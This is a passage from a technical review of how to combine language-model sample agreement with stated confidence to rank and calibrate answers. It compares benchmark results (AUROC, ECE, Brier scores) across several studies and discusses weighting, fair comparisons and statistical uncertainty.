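| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression won on the largest dataset but lost on the two small ones. Dawes suggests regression needs at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. By that rule, the earlier regression with three signal terms would need 45 to 60 labelled answers, and one with 20 inputs would need 300 to 400.

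The rule is probably too optimistic when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the fit then has few examples of the rarer outcome. If a language model is right 94% of the time, 100 labelled answers contain about six errors. In the study by Chauhan and colleagues, the best combiner failed to beat the best single signal in two of 32 cases. The language model was right 94% of the time in one of those cases and 8% of the time in the other.

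Equal weights do well because weights near the best ones give almost the same output, which Dawes calls a flat maximum. For two uncorrelated signals X and Y on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although the first weights Y four times as heavily relative to X as the second does. In the bell-curve model used earlier, independent signals with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 reach a combined AUROC of 0.839 with the best weights and 0.833 with equal ones. Weights fitted on a small sample could easily fall further below the best AUROC than equal weights do. The flat maximum fits Del and colleagues' finding that changing the weight made little difference in reasoning models.

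Equal weighting requires that higher values of each signal indicate a greater chance of a correct answer, and that the signals be on comparable scales. Dawes rescales every predictor to the same spread before adding them up and calls equal weighting without this step nonsensical. Rescaling agreement and stated confidence requires only unlabelled answers, but it can amplify noise. An equal average also assumes that both signals deserve positive weight. Labels can show whether a signal does, which depends on its strength and its correlation with the other signal.

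Chauhan and colleagues found that the choice of combiner made a modest difference to ranking. Averaged over the 20 short-answer cases, AUROC was 0.80 for the tuned average, 0.81 for logistic regression and 0.82 for random forests. They do not report an equally weighted average of the same signals, so the benefit of tuning the weights is unknown. The tuned average usually levelled off at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression at 200 to 300, while the tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. They also cite Bakman and colleagues (2025), who found that linear combinations beat the best single method with as few as 100 labelled answers.

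With fewer than about 100 labels, it seems safer to weight the signals equally and use the labels for Platt scaling, which has two parameters to estimate. With several hundred, logistic regression can improve both the ranking of answers and the calibration of their scores. Random forests are worth trying when the signals interact strongly, as they may have for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1, where a forest reached 0.90 and logistic regression 0.85.

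Any of these fits can become inaccurate when the language model changes. In the marking study described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 stated much lower confidence than Gemini 3 Flash on the same assignments, so coefficients fitted to one would be wrong for the other. Updating a model could have a similar effect. A user who keeps the labelled questions can rerun them on the new version, grade the new answers and refit the combiner, which requires sampling answers to a few hundred questions.

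## Whether the combination beats the better single signal

In the comparisons closest to fair, combining sample agreement with stated confidence sometimes raises AUROC by several hundredths and sometimes lowers it. The result seems to depend mostly on how evenly matched the two signals are. Many published gains are larger, but they often come from comparing the combination with a baseline that is weak, uses fewer model calls or scores different answers.

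### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should score the same answers to the same questions. Weighted votes and SteerConf also choose the answer, which can change AUROC without improving the confidence score. On GPT-3.5, for example, SteerConf reached a higher AUROC by returning answers that were right less often.

Each method should also use the same number of model calls. A combination built from five samples should be compared with agreement over five samples and with the average of five stated confidences. The better of these two is the baseline. If researchers pick it after seeing the test results, part of its lead over the other candidates may be luck, especially if there are many of them.

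The comparison should include a confidence interval for the difference between the methods. Separate intervals for each method can mislead, because a lucky set of questions raises both scores. Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.02. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2(1 − 0.8)), or about 0.013. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.028. A gain of 0.03 would be fairly convincing with the smaller standard error but could easily be chance with the larger one.

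Such an interval is usually found by drawing questions at random with replacement, computing both AUROCs on the drawn questions and recording the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for two other confidence signals, scoring both against the same labels. It calls the intervals exploratory because they do not correct for the number of models and datasets compared.

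That allowance can change the conclusions. In a study of agents, Lin and colleagues computed twelve paired differences on one set of tasks. Five of the 95% intervals excluded zero, but only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Refitting the learned scores on every random draw also roughly doubled the width of their intervals. The study did not test a score that combines agreement with stated confidence, so it provides a standard for such tests but no evidence about the combination.

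### A benchmark of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang ran the broadest comparison, testing 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions per dataset and five samples per question. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. GPT-5.1 judged whether the answers were right. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

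| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one call | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.245 |
| Stated distribution, one call | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Best agreement method (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| DiNCo, simplified | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.144 |
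| Stated distribution, five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.127 |

For a stated distribution, the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "None of the above". SelfCheckGPT uses a language-inference model to measure how strongly the samples contradict the answer.

The comparison of BSDetector with SelfCheckGPT is the fairest in the benchmark, because both scored the same low-temperature answers using the same five samples. BSDetector's main addition is the model's verdict on its own answer, with a weight of 0.3. BSDetector had the higher AUROC in only three of the twelve combinations, and its average AUROC was 0.007 lower. The verdict required extra calls, so on this evidence adding it was not worthwhile. Wang and Zhang do not report how well the verdict alone ranked answers, which might have explained the result.

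They also give no confidence intervals. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02 when 70% of 500 answers are right, and about 0.035 when 95% are. Averaging over twelve combinations would reduce the error to somewhat under 0.01 if the results were independent, but it is a little larger because the models answered the same questions. The difference between BSDetector and SelfCheckGPT could therefore be due to chance, as could the differences among the three best methods. SteerConf and the five-sample stated distribution each won six of the twelve combinations.

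### Agreement hidden in an averaged confidence

Averaging stated distributions over five samples did about as well as the best hybrid methods. The averaged score almost certainly includes agreement between the samples, so this is probably not a success for stated confidence alone.

Wang and Zhang group answers with the same meaning, average the stated confidences for each group and choose the group with the highest average. Samples with other answers seem to lower a group's average, because the typical score fell much more than it should if they were left out. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.643 with 26% of answers right, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.91. With five samples, ECE was 0.319 and accuracy 28%. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean score and accuracy, the mean score was at most 0.60.

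The likely explanation is that a sample with a different answer counts as zero confidence in the chosen one. Wang and Zhang's own account supports this, since they note that a few inconsistent samples can noticeably reduce the averaged confidence. If each sample gives one answer, the score is then

(sum of the confidences stated with a) / K = agreement × mean stated confidence.

This is a product of the two signals, and so a simple combination of them, though the benchmark classifies it as verbalised confidence. Its mean AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.722 for a single stated confidence. It beat the better of those two in ten of the twelve test settings, and its average margin over all twelve was 0.015.

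That comparison is not fully fair either. The stated-confidence baseline used one call instead of five, and the averaged method chose its own answers, which were right slightly more often (70.5% versus 69.6% for the answers that SelfCheckGPT scored). The benchmark does not include an average that leaves agreement out completely.

### What the hybrid results measure

The benchmark makes an important change to how DiNCo collects confidences. The original asks about each answer in a separate call, then divides by the total confidence. Wang and Zhang instead had the model list five answers with their confidences in one reply, to make it easier to get distinct answers.

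When those confidences add up to 1 or less, the division changes nothing. For example, if they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer keeps its 0.7. With an agreement of 0.8, the final score is 0.75, the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. Wang and Zhang do not report how often the total exceeds 1 and triggers the correction, so Simplified DiNCo may be close to a plain average for many questions. If so, its AUROC of 0.817 suggests that BSDetector's weak result comes more from using a coarse verdict than from averaging. DiNCo beat SelfCheckGPT in ten of the twelve combinations.

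SteerConf's lead depends partly on which answers it returned. Its highest AUROCs, 0.887 and 0.882, came from the two Qwen models on TriviaQA, where it answered 45.3% and 70.8% of questions correctly. The ordinary low-temperature answers were correct on 48.2% and 73.0%. The paper reports a mean accuracy of 71.6% for SteerConf on open-ended questions, the highest in its table of hybrid and other complex methods, but SteerConf's twelve values in that table average 69.0%.

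The ranking of methods might also change with the number of samples. In tests on Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rose with more samples for agreement methods but fluctuated without a steady gain for methods based on stated confidence.

### Calibration when the model is usually right

Averaging stated distributions gave the best calibration overall, with an ECE of 0.086. Comparisons with the agreement methods are rougher, because many of those methods do not produce numbers between 0 and 1, so their scores had to be converted. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for these conversions and other tuning.

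The combinations did badly when a single stated confidence was already well calibrated. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.010. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, and SteerConf raised it to 0.440. SteerConf's average score must have been about 0.52, although 96.4% of its answers were right.

Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini follows the most cautious of SteerConf's prompts too closely. An example with invented numbers shows how this could lower the score. Suppose its stated confidence is 0.95 under four of five prompts and 0.05 under the most cautious one. The mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the stability factor is 1/(1 + 0.36/0.77), or 0.68. Even if all five answers agree, the score is only 0.77 × 0.68 = 0.52.

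The failure was more in calibration than in ranking, since SteerConf's AUROC on those questions was 0.776, compared with 0.682 for a single stated confidence. Without GPT-5-mini, SteerConf's mean ECE over the three open-ended datasets would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.16. A user who wants probabilities should therefore check SteerConf on labelled answers from the model they are using.

### Multiple-choice questions

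Wang and Zhang also used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The results in the table are averages over the four models.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| Stated confidence, one call | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| SteerConf | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.809 | 0.110 |
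| Stated distribution, five samples | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| UF Calibration | 0.856 | 0.120 |
| T3 | 0.858 | 0.134 |

Agreement was a weak signal here, as expected if the models repeated their misconceptions. UF Calibration, which multiplies a measure of agreement by how firmly the model sticks to the option it chose, did much better. But T3 did equally well without measuring agreement. It has the model argue for each option in turn, then read all the arguments and state probabilities. The gain over semantic entropy therefore seems to come from making the model compare the options, so UF Calibration's success is weak evidence for combining signals.

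SteerConf ranked answers only slightly better than a single stated confidence did. It was more accurate than UF Calibration (79.6% against 76.6%), so these AUROCs were again computed on different sets of answers. T3's accuracy was instead low on DeepSeek-V3.2, at only 66.0%. The benchmark has no multiple-choice results for BSDetector or DiNCo.

### Two models and seventeen errors

Meyer and colleagues provide the most direct test of an equal average of stated confidence and agreement, with fixed answers and paired intervals. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and later excluded one with a disputed answer. Each model gave an answer with a stated confidence, then assessed that answer in a separate call and answered the question three more times. Agreement was the share of those three answers that matched the original. The last column gives the 95%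 interval for the change in AUROC when the equal average replaces stated confidence alone.

| Model | Stated confidence | Self-assessment | Agreement | Equal average | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.765 | 0.973 | −0.029 to 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.790 | 0.926 | −0.089 to 0.063 |

Averaging sample agreement with stated confidence helped DeepSeek slightly and hurt Claude slightly, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. For Claude, self-assessment was better than both the average and stated confidence. The average needed four calls and stated confidence needed one, so adding agreement brought no reliable gain despite the extra compute.

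DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, which leaves very little data for comparing rankings. Pairing each of DeepSeek's 90 right answers with each of its nine wrong ones gives 810 pairs, so its gain of 0.017 amounts to about 14 pairs. A single wrong answer that dropped below 14 right ones would produce the whole gain. The intervals are too wide to rule out either a useful improvement or a serious loss. Narrowing them to plus or minus 0.02 would take roughly 800 questions for DeepSeek and 1,400 for Claude, if each model kept making errors at its current rate.

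For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, all three extra answers repeated the error. These six errors therefore had the same agreement score as right answers with unanimous support, which helps explain agreement's low AUROC.

Labelling mistakes could easily have changed the result too. Automatic matching with TriviaQA's answer key counted 14 DeepSeek answers and 12 Claude answers as wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand, reclassified seven as right and dropped the disputed question. They did not describe checking the answers marked right, so some of those may be mislabelled. Rewording the self-assessment question also lowered Claude's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 with one version and 0.909 with another. Both drops are larger than the change from adding agreement to stated confidence.

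Ding ran an even smaller test, with gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The combined score was the average of each answer's ranks on the individual signals. It correlated with correctness about as well as agreement alone (0.30 against 0.31), while ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.13. The intervals for both correlations ran from nearly zero to more than 0.5.

The improvement in ECE may be partly a coincidence. Ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 have an average of 0.5 on any set of questions, which happens to be close to gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy on GPQA in Ding's larger experiments, where it answered about half of the questions correctly. The same score would be much too high on a test where the model was right a fifth of the time.

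### An early result on misinformation

Rank averaging is one way to improve calibration without predicting correctness any better. An older study, *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to show a similar pattern. It adapted BSDetector to political statements from the LIAR dataset. GPT-4 rated each statement's truthfulness ten times at temperature 1, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate call, it rated how certain it was of an initial rating. Rivera and colleagues combined this self-assessment with six measures computed from the samples, choosing the weight for each by cross-validation.

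| Measure from the samples | ECE alone | ECE combined | Brier alone | Brier combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most common rating | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.303 | 0.324 |
| Share matching the initial rating | 0.179 | 0.119 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Gap between most and least common ratings | 0.267 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| Mean distance from 50 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.334 |
| Standard deviation | 0.361 | 0.112 | 0.421 | 0.322 |
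| Sum of deviations from the mean | 0.376 | 0.133 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

Self-assessment alone had an ECE of 0.260 and a Brier score of 0.319. Every combination had a lower ECE than the better of its two signals, but none had a lower Brier score. Rivera and colleagues conclude that hybrid methods are superior, but the Brier scores do not support that conclusion. They report no AUROC for the combined scores, so it is unclear whether ranking improved.

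The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4 classified about 67% of the statements correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.67 would produce a Brier score of 0.22. A confidence score with an ECE of 0.076 should normally have a Brier score close to that or lower, but the reported one is 0.334, so at least one of the two metrics is doubtful.

The best combination also put most of its weight, 0.9, on one signal, the mean distance of GPT-4's ratings from 50. That signal is closer to a stated confidence than to agreement, because it measures how extreme the ratings were and can be high or low even when all the samples agree. It worked nearly as well at temperature 0, with an ECE of 0.168 compared with 0.139 at temperature 1.

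### How relative strength explains the differences

The two-signal model helps reconcile Meyer and colleagues' results with the consistent gains that Del and colleagues found in reasoning models. Let q be the weaker signal's separation divided by the stronger one's, with separations computed from their AUROCs. Rearranging the earlier condition, an equal average beats the stronger signal only if the correlation ρ within right answers and within wrong ones satisfies

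ρ < (1 + q)²/2 − 1.

For DeepSeek Flash, the AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.765 give q = 0.42, so ρ has to be below about 0.01 for the average to beat the better signal. Two sensible confidence signals will often correlate more than that. For Del and colleagues' two-sample averages in mathematics, the AUROCs of 0.734 and 0.706 give q = 0.87, and the average can beat the better signal at correlations as high as 0.74. The table extends the calculation and compares measured AUROCs with those the model predicts for uncorrelated signals.

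| Results | Stronger signal | Weaker signal | Average helps if ρ is below | Predicted at ρ = 0 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.01 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.17 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Mathematics, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.74 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.84 | 0.887 | 0.884 |
| STEM, 2 samples | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.30 | 0.788 | 0.802 |
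| STEM, 8 samples | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.77 | 0.851 | 0.820 |

The model correctly suggests that averaging is risky for Meyer and colleagues' two language models and fairly safe for Del and colleagues' three. It predicts the size of the gains less well. With two samples, the measured AUROCs in mathematics and STEM are higher than it predicts even for uncorrelated signals, so it could match them only if the correlation were negative. With eight samples, it matches the measured AUROCs at more plausible correlations of about 0.03 in mathematics and 0.29 in STEM.

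The model probably fits poorly with two samples because it assumes a bell curve, while two-sample agreement leaves many pairs tied, which stated confidence can then order. The figures are also averages over several language models and tasks, including the very small AIME set, whereas the bell-curve model describes a single group of answers.

DeepSeek Flash is the other exception. Its average did better than the model predicts at ρ = 0, but with only nine errors, this is weak evidence against the model. The model also assumes that the two signals have equal spreads, while agreement over three samples usually varies more than stated confidence. This should make a raw average even riskier when agreement is the weaker signal.

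Wang and Zhang's separate results show a larger average gain when the two signals are closer in quality. In four of their twelve open-ended combinations, the AUROCs of one stated confidence and SelfCheckGPT were more than 0.10 apart, and the five-sample product of agreement and stated confidence beat the better signal by only 0.002 on average. In the other eight, the average gain was 0.022. The largest gain came from DeepSeek-V3.2 on TriviaQA, where the signals scored 0.735 and 0.722 and the product reached 0.802. GPT-5-mini fit the pattern less well. Its signals were only 0.05 to 0.06 apart on TriviaQA and CoQA, but the product gained just 0.002 on TriviaQA and lost 0.009 on CoQA.

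The original DiNCo experiments fit the same pattern. Averaging lowered AUROC only for Qwen3-32B, where repaired confidence beat agreement by at least 0.10. In Cong and colleagues' short-answer grading study, both signals ranked answers moderately well, and a learned combiner ranked them better than either signal did. The combiner also used other inputs, so this result is weaker evidence.

When one signal is much stronger, changing the weights can keep the combination from doing worse than that signal alone, but may not bring a useful gain. If DeepSeek Flash's two signals correlated at 0.3, the model predicts that equal weights would lower AUROC from 0.956 to 0.934. The best weights would raise it only to 0.957 and would require three extra calls for every question.
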